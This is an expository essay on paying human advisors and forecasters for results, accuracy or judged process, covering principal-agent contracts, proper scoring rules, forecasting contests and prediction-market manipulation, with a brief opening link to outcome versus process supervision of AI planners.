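# Paying Human Advisors and Forecasters for Results or for Judged Quality, and What It Teaches About Training AI Planners

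## What it means to pay an advisor for results or for judged quality

Economists treat advice as one case of the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to do a job or give advice. Patients rely on doctors in this way, and shareholders rely on managers. The two parties' interests differ somewhat, and the agent usually knows things the principal does not, so how the principal sets the agent's pay matters a good deal. A client can tie an advisor's fee to the outcome, to the accuracy of the advisor's forecast, or to how good a competent judge thought the advice was before the outcome was known. Similarly, developers who train AI systems to write plans can reward a system when its plan works (outcome supervision) or when a judge approves of the plan or its steps (process supervision). Economists have studied the human version of the problem since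 the 1970s.

Suppose a baker hires an advisor to study a district and tell her whether to open a second shop there. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguishes two problems that a principal like her can face, hidden action and hidden information, and she has both. The usual example of hidden action is effort. She cannot tell whether the advisor spent three weeks counting passers-by or an afternoon with a map. Economists often call this problem moral hazard, a term from insurance, where a fire policy makes its holder less careful and gives a few holders a reason for arson. With hidden information, the advisor learns something that she does not know and acts on it, so she could watch everything he does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do.

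### Three ways to set the fee

Under results pay, an advisor earns more the better things turn out for the client. The baker might offer her advisor a tenth of the new shop's first-year profit. She then has to measure that profit from accounts that neither side can falsify, and the advisor has to wait a year for his money. A large part of the appeal is that she doesn't have to understand the advice.

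Accuracy pay depends on how close a forecast came to what happened, whether or not the client liked the outcome. If the advisor forecasts sales of 300,000 and the shop sells 300,000, he is paid in full even if the shop lost money. The baker needs a written forecast specific enough to check, and the event has to take place. She also needs to choose the payment formula carefully, because a careless one can reward the advisor for misreporting his forecast. Under a proper scoring rule, he expects to earn the most by reporting what he believes. Neither results pay nor accuracy pay can be settled until the event has happened, and "outcome-based pay" refers to both.

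Process pay depends on a judge's view of the advice or the method, formed without using the result. The advisor can be paid without waiting for the result, even if the advice is not to open the shop and there are never any profits to share or sales to compare with the forecast. But someone competent to judge the advisor's reasoning has to see it, and human judges have weaknesses of their own. If the client is the judge, she can also avoid paying the bonus by pretending to be disappointed. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, point out that such a contract has to be self-enforcing, because the client will report her opinion truthfully only if the advisor can make her worse off for lying. In practice, the threat is often that the advisor will stop dealing with her.

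### The linear contract

How large should the advisor's share of the result be? The standard model gives him a salary and a share:

pay = s + b × result, where result = a + noise.

Here a is the advisor's effort and the noise, which has mean zero and variance σ², stands for everything else that moves the result, such as the weather or a rival across the street. Effort costs the advisor ca²/2, so that each extra hour hurts more than the one before. He also dislikes risk, to a degree r, while the client is indifferent to it. For a fee that swings with the result he therefore requires compensation, and in this model it comes to rb²σ²/2. What the contract is worth to him is

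s + ba − ca²/2 − rb²σ²/2.

He raises his effort until the last unit costs as much as it earns him, which happens at ca = b, or a = b/c. The salary only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best share is the one that maximises their joint gain, a − ca²/2 − rb²σ²/2. Putting b/c in place of a and maximising over b gives

b = 1/(1 + rcσ²).

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, derives the same expression for a more general cost of effort.

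With r = c = 1 and σ² = 1, the best share is 0.5, the advisor's effort is 0.5 and the joint gain is 0.25. With σ² = 9, the best share and the effort both fall to 0.1, and the joint gain falls to 0.05. If the client kept the share at 0.5 in the noisier case, the advisor would work just as hard as before, since noise does not affect his choice of effort at a given share. But the compensation for risk would rise from 0.125 to 1.125, and the client would have to pay it through the salary or lose him. The joint gain would be −0.75, so the two would do better with no results pay. If there were no noise, or if the advisor did not mind risk, the best share would be 1, and he would in effect buy the venture for a fixed sum and keep whatever it earned.

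Holmström gives a reason beyond convenience for making pay rise in a straight line with results. If the noise in results follows a normal distribution, a very bad result is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so in theory a flat fee with a severe penalty for very bad results comes close to the ideal contract. Such schemes do badly once the agent can watch his progress. A salesman who is far short of his monthly target, or already past it, pushes the next sale into the following month. He has no reason to do this under a linear contract, because each extra sale always earns him the same amount. Holmström and the economist Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that the linear contract is the best one when the agent adjusts his effort as he goes and has a particular form of risk aversion.

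The advisor's pay can also be negative. If the shop loses 40,000 and b is 0.1, the loss takes 4,000 off his pay, and if his salary is less than that, he owes the baker money. An agent can't pay more than he has, and many contracts limit his losses further. Under this limited liability, an agent loses less from bad results than he gains from good ones. It rules out selling the venture to an advisor of modest means. It also makes his pay something like an option, since pay rises with profit but stops falling at a minimum, as many fund managers' fees do.

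The evidence that noisier results lead to weaker incentives is poor. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, collected eleven studies of executives' pay. Three found weaker incentives where risk was greater, three found stronger ones and five found no relation. In farming, sharecroppers kept a larger part of the crop where returns were more variable, which is the opposite of the prediction. Prendergast explains this with the example of a construction company that knows how business works in Canada. It tells its manager there what to do, checks that he does it, and pays him a salary. In Armenia the company has little idea what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to him and ties his pay to the project's profit. Uncertainty about the right action can therefore be a reason to tie more of his pay to results, even though noise in those results is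 a reason to tie less. A client who seeks advice is usually closer to the company's position in Armenia. But the argument requires a good measure of results, and Prendergast notes that the conclusion can reverse if Armenian accounts are also easier to falsify.

A laboratory experiment gives the formula more support, at least as a description of what principals do. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González found that principals raised fixed pay and cut performance pay when the link between effort and output was noisier. Agents produced substantially more in the noisier setting despite the weaker incentives, which the model would not predict.

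### Adding other evidence to the result

So far the client has looked only at the result. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when she should use something else as well, and the answer has become known as the informativeness principle: a further signal is valuable if and only if it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the result already carries. Formally, write x for the result, y for the further signal and f(x, y; a) for their joint probability density when the effort is a. The signal is worthless exactly when

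f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

because effort then enters only through x, and anyone who knows x learns nothing more about effort from y.

In burglary insurance, the principle excludes a measure from the formula for what the owner pays. Good locks make a burglary less likely but do not affect how much the burglar takes, so the fact of the burglary is evidence about the owner's precautions and the size of the loss is not. If the insurer does not mind risk, the owner should therefore pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should cover the rest. For the baker, the principle mostly gives reasons to add measures. Takings at other shops in the district are not direct evidence of her advisor's effort, but they show whether it was a bad year for everyone, so she can use them to reduce the effect of luck on his pay.

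A judge's opinion of the report can be a signal of this kind, which is the basic reason to add process evidence to results. In Marginal Revolution's *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016), the combined wage is a base, plus a weight times output, plus a weight times the second signal, which might be a subjective evaluation. In the linear model, suppose the judge's score equals the advisor's effort plus an error of variance τ², independent of the noise in the result. The best contract weights each signal in inverse proportion to its variance, and the combined measure's variance, σ²τ²/(σ² + τ²), replaces σ² in the formula. If σ² = 9, as before, and τ² = 1, the combined variance is 0.9 and the two shares add up to about 0.53, with 0.47 on the judge's score and 0.05 on the result. The joint gain rises from 0.05 to about 0.26. With a very noisy judge, τ² = 81, the total share rises only from 0.1 to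 0.11. This is still an improvement, consistent with Holmstrom's proof that any informative signal helps, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use.

The proviso matters because competent judges charge for their time, and the principle doesn't specify how much a given signal is worth. Holmstrom suggests that the client can save money by having the work inspected only when the result is bad, or at random. Inspecting only after bad results fits poorly with process pay, because a judge who knows why he was given the report knows the result. The 1979 proof also has a technical limitation, since it assumes that the agent's best effort can be found from the point where his marginal gain is zero. Chaigneau and Gottlieb (2018) examine the principle without that assumption in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*.

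### Work that nobody measures

All of this assumes that the advisor has only one task. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an agent with several. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics said would lead teachers to drop curiosity and creative thinking in favour of whatever the tests covered. In the model, the agent divides his attention between tasks, and spending time on one makes time on the others more burdensome. Pay therefore affects both how much he works and which tasks he works on. If the baker pays only for an accurate sales forecast, the advisor will put his hours into the forecast and have less time to notice that the lease has a bad clause or that the new shop will take customers from the old one.

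She can get more of the unmeasured work either by paying for some measure of it, however poor, or by lowering the reward for what she does measure. If attention moves freely between tasks and there is no measure at all of one important task, the best contract is a fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose courtesy, attention to detail and "helpful advice" she cannot. The result holds even if the contractor does not mind risk, so it does not depend on the argument about noise.

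It does depend on three other conditions. The job must be worthless without the unmeasured part. The contractor must be willing to do some work for a flat fee, out of interest or pride, because a flat fee is useless with someone who does nothing without a bonus. The tasks must also compete. Where doing one makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task encourages both, and the best share goes up. For example, an advisor who has to forecast sales carefully may well find the bad clause in the lease along the way. Whether the tasks compete or help each other depends on the particular job and can't be derived from the model.

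A related problem arises when an advisor can raise the measure through effort that has no value to the client. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, which pushed its branch managers to sell more products to existing customers. As the targets became harder to meet, some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. Process pay is also vulnerable, since an advisor can spend his hours on the parts of a report that a judge is likely to notice.

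### How an advisor differs from a worker

In the linear model, effort adds directly to the result. An advisor provides information, which improves the result only if it changes what somebody does. Celentani, Loveira and Ruiz-Verdú (2010), in *Executive Pay with Observable Decisions*, model this with an expert who must choose between two courses of action, each of which will succeed or fail. Effort improves the expert's forecast of which will succeed but doesn't change the odds of either. The result can therefore be very weak evidence of effort. If the advisor studies the district for three weeks and confirms what the baker would have done anyway, her profit is the same as if he had done no work. The baker also acts on the advice herself, so her profit partly reflects how well she runs the shop.

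An expert's recommendation can be evidence of his effort, but the informativeness principle does not carry over directly, because he chooses what to recommend. Suppose most second shops fail. A lazy advisor would say "don't open", so "open" is some sign that he did the work. But if the baker pays a premium for "open", he may say it whatever he found. Celentani and colleagues show that pay should still depend, in nearly all cases, on the decision as well as on its success, because this gives the expert the right incentives with less risk. When he can predict both courses about equally well, the best contract pays him more, for the same result, if he picks the course that looked worse at the outset. In their model, the expert makes the decision himself, and the premium has to be small enough that he still prefers the right choice to the better-paid one.

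Often the client cannot tell good advice from bad even afterwards. Economists call such products credence goods, and MacLeod and Tan count the services of doctors, lawyers, consultants and financial advisers among them. They give the example of a car owner whose mechanic makes repairs that prevented an accident if the car was faulty and wasted money if it was sound. The owner sees no accident either way. The baker is in the same position if she takes the advice not to open a second shop, because she never finds out how it would have done. She then has no shop results on which to base results pay, and her own opinion of the advice is not very reliable either, so process pay would need a judge who knows the trade better than she does.

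Arrow noticed that doctors' fees do not depend on whether patients recover, even though medicine fits the theory of agency almost perfectly and the theory's main recommendation is to pay for results. Malpractice liability is a partial exception. Patients rely mostly on doctors' reputations and on the professional ethics doctors learn in training. Arrow also observed that superiors judge executives, and professors judge students, on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. He thought such evaluations lay outside the usual boundaries of economic analysis.

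## Weather forecasters and contest entrants paid for accuracy

Accuracy pay needs a formula that turns a forecast and an event into a sum of money. The obvious formula is the percentage of forecasts that come true, and an American tornado forecaster showed by accident in 1884 how badly it can work. That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

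| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| "No tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who wrote "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

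The whole difference comes from Finley's 100 tornado forecasts. He got 28 right and 72 wrong, so he would have had 44 more correct forecasts if he had never issued a warning. A forecaster who wants a high percentage correct should predict a tornado only when he thinks one is more likely than not, which is rare in a district where tornadoes occur in fewer than 2% of forecast periods. If the Army had paid Finley by his percentage correct, he would have had a financial incentive to stop issuing warnings.

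Gilbert and two others soon proposed measures that give no credit for hits due to chance. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast (28 of 51) and subtracted the share of quiet periods in which he raised a false alarm (72 of 2,752). This gives Finley 0.523, and it gives zero to anyone who makes the same forecast every time. Paying forecasters by this score would encourage too many tornado warnings, the opposite of the problem with paying by the percentage correct. One more correct warning adds 1/51 to the score and one more false alarm subtracts only 1/2,752, so a forecaster would do best to predict a tornado whenever he put the chance above about 1.8%.

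### Brier's rule

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a formula for forecasts stated as probabilities. The forecaster reports a probability q, and his penalty is the squared distance between q and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Suppose he believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. His expected penalty is then

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.7)².

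The squared term is zero at q = 0.7 and positive everywhere else, so he expects the smallest penalty, 0.21, when he reports what he believes. If he reports 1 he expects 0.30, and if he reports 0.5 he expects 0.25. For any other belief p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest only when q = p. Brier's rule is therefore strictly proper.

Without the squaring, honesty would not be the best strategy. If the penalty were the plain distance between q and the outcome, the same forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. He would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. Under a linear rule, anyone who thinks an event more likely than not therefore does best by saying it is sure to happen. People still commonly use linear rules, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020).

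Finley could also have scored better under Brier's rule by reporting probabilities. If his yes-or-no forecasts count as certainties, the 95 wrong ones give him a penalty of 95 points, compared with 51 for forecasting "no tornado" every time. But tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings and only 0.9% of his other forecasts. If he had reported those two probabilities instead, his total penalty would have been about 43. He could not have known the exact frequencies beforehand, but he evidently knew something about tornadoes that yes-or-no forecasts gave him no way to express.

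There are infinitely many strictly proper rules. The computer scientist John McCarthy (in 1956) and the statistician Leonard Savage (in 1971) worked out what they have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery gave a general version in 2007. Let G(p) be the score that an honest forecaster with belief p expects. The rule is proper if and only if G is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and each report pays according to the tangent to G at that point. In symbols, roughly as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, set it out, a forecaster who believes p and reports r expects

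S(r, p) = G(r) + g(r) · (p − r),

where g(r) is the slope of G at r. The right-hand side is the height of the tangent at r, measured above the point p. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report can earn him more than G(p), and an honest one earns exactly that. If G is strictly convex, each tangent touches the curve only once and every other report does worse. For Brier's rule, written as a reward of 1 minus the penalty, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p), a U-shaped curve that is 1 at both ends and 0.75 in the middle.

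Papireddygari and Waggoner (2022), in *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules*, treat a proper rule as a menu of contracts, which is perhaps the easiest way to see why it works. Suppose the baker from the previous section wants to know whether her second shop will sell more than 300,000 in its first year. She offers her advisor three contracts. The first pays 100 if sales pass that figure and nothing otherwise. The second pays 91 if they pass it and 51 if they don't. The third pays 75 either way. An advisor who puts the chance at 0.7 expects 70, 79 and 75 from them, so he takes the second, and she can infer his belief from his choice. These are the payments under Brier's rule, multiplied by 100, for reports of 1, 0.7 and 0.5.

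However, the rules differ in how they rank forecasters and in how much a forecaster can lose. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7, and one forecaster reports 0.9 while another reports 0.51. Under Brier's rule, the report of 0.51 has the better expected score. Under the spherical rule, which is also strictly proper, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that the report of 0.9 does better, by 0.73 to 0.71. The logarithmic rule, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, has no lower limit. A forecaster who reports 0 for an event that occurs owes an infinite amount, so a client can't use this rule with an advisor who has limited liability unless she bars extreme reports.

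### Paying for research

All of this assumes that the forecaster already has a belief to report, but the baker's advisor first has to do three weeks of counting. Proper rules give him a reason to do it, because better information raises his expected score. Suppose he and the baker both start at 0.5, and the counting would move him to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Under Brier's rule, his expected reward rises from 0.75 to 0.91. He gains 0.16 because the expected-reward curve is convex, so it is higher on average at 0.1 and 0.9 than at 0.5.

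Whether he does the counting depends on the stake. If the baker pays him 10,000 times the score, the research is worth 1,600 to him, and if it costs him 2,000 he will skip it and honestly report 0.5. She would have to raise the stake to 12,500 to cover his cost. Under the logarithmic rule, the value of a piece of research is the stake times the mutual information between the research and the event, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, derives this formula and concludes that the stake is in effect the price of information. In the baker's case the mutual information is about 0.37, using natural logarithms, so a stake of about 5,400 would cover the cost. Proper rules all encourage him equally to report what he believes, but they differ in how much he will spend on research. The thesis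 *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares them by how precise a forecast they induce when each further observation costs the expert something.

McCarthy studied the research problem in his 1956 paper and described it many years later in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client wants a weatherman to run exactly the experiments that she would run herself if she bore his costs and received her own profits. According to McCarthy (1981), the solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business, along with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiments. McCarthy noted that the weatherman may be unable to afford the business, a difficulty that the linear contract shares. He also admitted that the mathematician Gleason had found an error in the paper's treatment of events with only two outcomes, and that he himself had lost interest and never understood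 the issue.

The baker would like to pay her advisor 12,500 × (0.25 − penalty). This gives him nothing if he does no research and reports 0.5, and an average of 2,000, the value of his time, if he does the research. But when he reports 0.9 and sales disappoint, he owes her 7,000. If he can't pay, she has to add a constant so that the fee never falls below zero, and Brier's rule then costs her an average of 11,375 for the same 2,000 worth of research.

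A much cheaper rule is for the baker to pay 5,000 if the advisor correctly says which side of 300,000 the sales will fall on, and nothing if he is wrong. A guess earns him 2,500 on average and the research raises that to 4,500, which just covers his costs. In this example, no contract without negative payments can get the research done for less. Papireddygari and Waggoner show that the cheapest rule under limited liability generally has this shape, with G rising in straight lines from a single point at the belief held before the research. The rule is proper but not strictly proper, because the baker learns only which side the advisor favours, not how confident he is.

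It also requires her to know what he would believe without the research, how much he would learn from it and what it would cost him. If the research really costs him 2,600, he will take the contract, guess instead of doing it and collect 2,500 on average, and she will not be able to tell. Li and Libgober (2023) write in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* that the earliest study they know of on paying forecasters to acquire information is Kent Osband's, from 1989. In 2002 the decision analyst Robert Clemen designed proper rules that lead an expert to run whatever number of trials the client chooses, but the client needs to know what the trials cost. Braverman and Oshri (2018) object in *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* that experts may regard their costs as private and may lie about them to raise their fees.

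Their remedy is an auction. The client works out how much each possible forecast would be worth to her and offers a proper rule that pays the expert that amount, less a fixed charge. The experts bid by naming the highest charge they would accept. The highest bidder gets the job but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding below his true limit. If the best expert could generate a net value of 5,000 and the runner-up 3,500, the client expects to gain 3,500 and the winner 1,500. The client doesn't need to know the experts' costs, but she needs several of them to bid and gets a forecast from only one. An expert who finds nothing new expects to lose the fixed charge, so the auction is another version of selling the business and suits only experts who can bear a loss.

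Research also takes time, and the expert decides when to stop. Li and Libgober consider an analyst who searches a company's accounts for warning signs before an investment. The client sees neither his effort nor what he finds. If the client promised him more for findings that take longer, he could stop working for a while and misreport later. They show that a single report at the end, scored by a fixed rule, gets as much work out of him as any more complicated contract if any sign he finds settles the question, or if signs can point in only one direction. When signs can point either way without being conclusive, the client may need to make the payments depend on when the analyst reports.

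### Forecasters who dislike risk

Under a proper scoring rule, honest reporting maximises a forecaster's expected score, but a risk-averse forecaster doesn't try to maximise expected money. For example, a forecaster might believe an event has a probability of 0.7 and value money by its square root, so that each extra unit matters less to him than the last. Under Brier's rule, an honest report pays him 0.91 if the event happens and 0.51 if it doesn't. Reporting 0.65 narrows the gap to 0.88 and 0.58, which he prefers even though his average pay is slightly lower. A client who took his report at face value would think him less sure than he is. She could adjust the payments to cancel the effect if she knew exactly how he values money, but she rarely knows this.

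The usual fix is to pay in lottery tickets. The client sets a single prize and makes the score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability of winning it. She can do this by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and paying out if it is below the score. The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 now has a 79% chance of the prize if he reports honestly, a 78.75% chance if he reports 0.65 and a 70% chance if he reports 1. Because he can win only the whole prize or nothing, his attitude to amounts in between no longer matters, and he wants the highest chance of winning. Braverman and Oshri cite an experiment by Hossain and Okui in which a rule designed to work whatever the forecaster's attitude to risk elicited better probabilities than the quadratic rule did. The drawback is that good forecasters will sometimes win nothing.

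### Prizes for the best score

Outside laboratories, forecasters' pay rarely depends directly on a proper score. Witkowski and colleagues observe that most real forecasting takes place in competitions, where organisers rank the entrants and reward those at the top. Netflix offered $1,000,000 for the best predictions of how users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and paid for them to travel to a conference. This approach is practical for organisers because a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay.

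When only the best score wins, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that honest reporting is the best strategy. Suppose ten rivals all report 0.6 for some event, you also believe 0.6, and the best Brier score takes the prize. If you report 0.6, you tie with all ten and have a 9% chance of winning. If you report 1, you win outright whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Your expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.40, but your earnings now depend on your rank. A report of 0.61 would win just as often against honest rivals, but the reason to go higher is that they may exaggerate too. If all ten reported 1, though, you would do better to stay at 0.6 and win alone 40% of the time. Entrants who think about one another will therefore tend to spread out, and their reports will depend partly on what their rivals report.

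Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both their score and beating someone else. Such a forecaster should typically push his reported probability towards 0 or 1, so he can look overconfident even when his beliefs are accurate. A client who understands this incentive can correct for it and recover usable probabilities, but only if she knows how competitive the forecasters are.

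Some contestants choose forecasts for their chance of winning instead of their accuracy. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict American college basketball games. In his account, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled the games and the other entrants' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The organisers therefore got forecasts that he had not optimised for accuracy, and he spent part of his effort predicting his competitors instead of basketball.

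Exaggerated forecasts don't necessarily make the crowd's forecast worse. Lichtendahl and two co-authors showed in 2013 that, in a model where forecasters have both shared and private information, a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. Honest forecasters all rely on the shared information, so their average gives it too much weight, and exaggeration partly offsets this. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently beat the simple average in practice, and that these methods can take advantage of honest reports.

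Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a contest can reward misreporting however many questions it has, although many people who run contests believe that the problem disappears with enough questions because luck averages out. Suppose an expert knows that each of 100 independent events has a 60% chance, while everyone else knows only enough to report 50%. If she reports 0.6, she beats them when more than 55 of the events happen, which has a probability of about 82%. If she reports 0.55, she needs only 53 events and wins about 94% of the time. If she reports 0.51, she needs 51 and wins about 97% of the time. The best forecaster in the contest therefore has a reason to report much less confidence than she has, because she needs only a small lead and a cautious report makes one more likely. Her rivals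 have the opposite incentive and gamble on extreme reports.

How much this matters depends on the size of her lead. If the events had a 90% chance instead, she would win more than 99.9% of the time by being honest over just 32 of them, so hedging would gain her almost nothing. Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters are roughly honest if each thinks they have a real chance of winning and is sufficiently unsure what the other will report. The researchers expect this in contests with a moderate number of questions, such as geopolitical tournaments.

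### Lotteries that restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can make honesty strictly best in all circumstances. There are only finitely many possible winners and infinitely many possible reports, so some changes in a report make no difference to who wins. Their solution is again a lottery. With n forecasters and a score R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins the prize with probability

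1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average score of the others).

These probabilities always add up to 1. The formula adapts a scheme from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004), which pays each forecaster relative to the average payment to the others. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the best way to raise the chance of winning is to raise the expected value of R, which under a proper rule means reporting honestly.

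Witkowski and colleagues give the example of two forecasters who put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.9. In an ordinary contest, the first forecaster expects a 20% chance of winning with an honest report and an 80% chance with a report above 0.9. In the lottery, the same forecaster expects a 50.5% chance with an honest report and a 48.5% chance with a report of 1. The lottery therefore favors honesty, but only slightly, and the more accurate forecaster hardly wins more often than the other. With n entrants, no forecaster's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster would win a contest with 100 entrants at most 2% of the time.

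With many questions, the organiser can do better by holding a separate lottery on each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of questions grows, but it does so slowly. *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lottery method needs on the order of n log n events to identify the best of n forecasters, while an ordinary contest among honest forecasters would need on the order of log n. For 100 entrants, that is roughly a hundred times as many events. A later compromise by Frongillo and colleagues adds noise to the choice of winner. It needs only about as many events as the ordinary contest, and forecasters report something close to their beliefs.

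As of August 2025, Srinivasan and colleagues knew of no significant competition that had used either method. Organisers still add up the scores and give the prize to the best total. The researchers think one important reason is the methods' randomness, because organisers want the same set of forecasts always to produce the same winner. Their own proposal, WOMAC, has no lottery and compares each forecast with a weighted combination of the other entrants' forecasts, choosing the weights to fit the outcomes of the other questions. If an event with a true chance of 5% occurs, an expert who reported 6% would score terribly against the outcome, but quite well against an estimate of 4% from the best of the other entrants.

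In tests on real forecasting data, WOMAC was better than the standard method at predicting people's performance on further questions. It uses the other forecasts as evidence about skill, which is consistent with the informativeness principle. The evidence that entrants would forecast honestly under WOMAC is less direct. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty can be an equilibrium when organisers score forecasts against the true probabilities, but their proof does not cover the estimates that WOMAC has to use instead. A forecaster scored against those estimates might gain by guessing what the best of the other forecasters will say.

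### Economists who stand out or herd

Professional economic forecasters seldom compete for a formal prize, but their reputations give them similar incentives. In 1999, Laster, Bennett and Geoum studied twenty years of American growth forecasts from the *Blue Chip* survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost any individual's, yet many forecasters regularly departed from it by a wide margin. They attribute this to the publicity a firm gains when its economist is the only one to get a surprising year right. As they predicted, the departures were largest at the kinds of firm that gain most from publicity.

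Other forecasters have reason to stay close to the consensus. Hong, Kubik and Solomon found in 2000 that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than established ones to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, and that they stayed closer to the consensus. Owen Lamont found that macroeconomists' forecasts became more radical and less accurate as they grew older and better established. In a 2006 paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that theory allows for both exaggeration and conformity. A contest with one winner makes forecasts too different from one another. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed, and whose audience takes forecasts at face value, will instead move their forecast towards what everyone already expected, because people with good information are usually not far from it.

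These studies infer motives from patterns in the forecasts because nobody can observe what the economists believed. A stubborn economist with an unusual model would also depart from the consensus every year. But stubbornness and unusual models are less able to explain the differences between types of employer and stages of a career. Those differences suggest that a client who scores forecasts by a strictly proper rule may still get distorted ones if the forecasters care more about what other people think of them than about their scores.

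### Forecasts that leave the event alone

McCarthy also assumed in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event". Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote this condition in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and note that most later work makes the same assumption. It held for Finley's tornado forecasts, which could affect people but not the weather. General William B. Hazen ended those forecasts in 1887 because of a belief that predicting a tornado would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself, according to NOAA's *Our Stories*, a history from the US weather agency.

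The expected penalty under Brier's formula is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², where p is the chance of the event and q is the forecast. The argument for honesty depends only on the second term, on the assumption that the forecaster cannot change p. If he can, he can reduce the first term as well. By moving the chance of an event from 0.7 to 0.9 and reporting 0.9, he cuts his expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.09. He would do equally well by moving it to 0.1 and reporting 0.1, whichever outcome the client preferred.

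## Market traders and public forecasters who can change the event

A forecaster can change the chance of an event by acting on the world or just by publishing the forecast. The clearest examples of acting on the world come from prediction markets, where people can bet on events that some of them control. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. A price of 20 cents on a $1 contract suggests that traders collectively put the chance at about 20%. Trading is a form of accuracy pay because anyone whose estimate is better than the market's can expect to profit.

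Suppose a trader buys 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each, and the true chance of the event is 20%. He has paid $2,000 for contracts worth $2,000 on average, so he expects no profit. If he can then raise the chance to 90%, the contracts will be worth $9,000 on average and he expects to gain $7,000. Ignoring any harm to other people, he will do it if it costs him less than that, counting the risk of getting caught. Economists call this outcome manipulation.

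Brier's rule, which rewards a forecaster for making an event more predictable in either direction, creates a weaker temptation. At a stake of $10,000 times the score, the same change would be worth only $700. The trader wants the event to go the way he bet, and he chooses the size of his stake. But he is limited by having to find people who will take the other side. In a small market, an order for 10,000 contracts would push the price well above 20 cents before he had bought them all.

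### Employees who bet on their own projects

Companies such as Google and Hewlett-Packard have run internal prediction markets on questions like whether a project will finish on time. Some of the employees who trade in these markets also work on the project, so they can influence the outcome they bet on. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, offered what they believed was the first formal analysis of this problem. In their model, each employee starts with an opinion, receives some private information, and decides how much to bet and how hard to push the project forward or hold it back. A push of size m adds m to the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). The cost of a push rises more and more steeply with its size and is the same in either direction.

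Everyone who bets on success pushes for it, and everyone who bets against it pushes the other way. For traders with a standard form of risk aversion, the best push m satisfies

c′(m) = (π − p)/A,

where c′(m) is the cost of pushing slightly harder, π is the trader's own estimate of the chance of success, p is the market price and A is the trader's aversion to risk. People therefore interfere more when they disagree more with the market, and less when they dislike risk.

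For example, suppose two equally cautious employees estimate the chance of success at 50% and 10%. In this model the market price is then 25%, which is 25 points from the optimist's estimate and 15 from the pessimist's. If extra effort gets harder in proportion to the effort already made, the optimist makes 25 units of effort for every 15 by the pessimist. Thirty of those 40 units cancel out, wasting the employees' time, and the other ten make success more likely. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that with two such traders the net push is always towards an even chance, upwards when the price is below 50% and downwards when it is above. A given change in the log-odds moves a probability most when it is near 50%, so the trader whose estimate is closer to 50% has more to gain from interfering.

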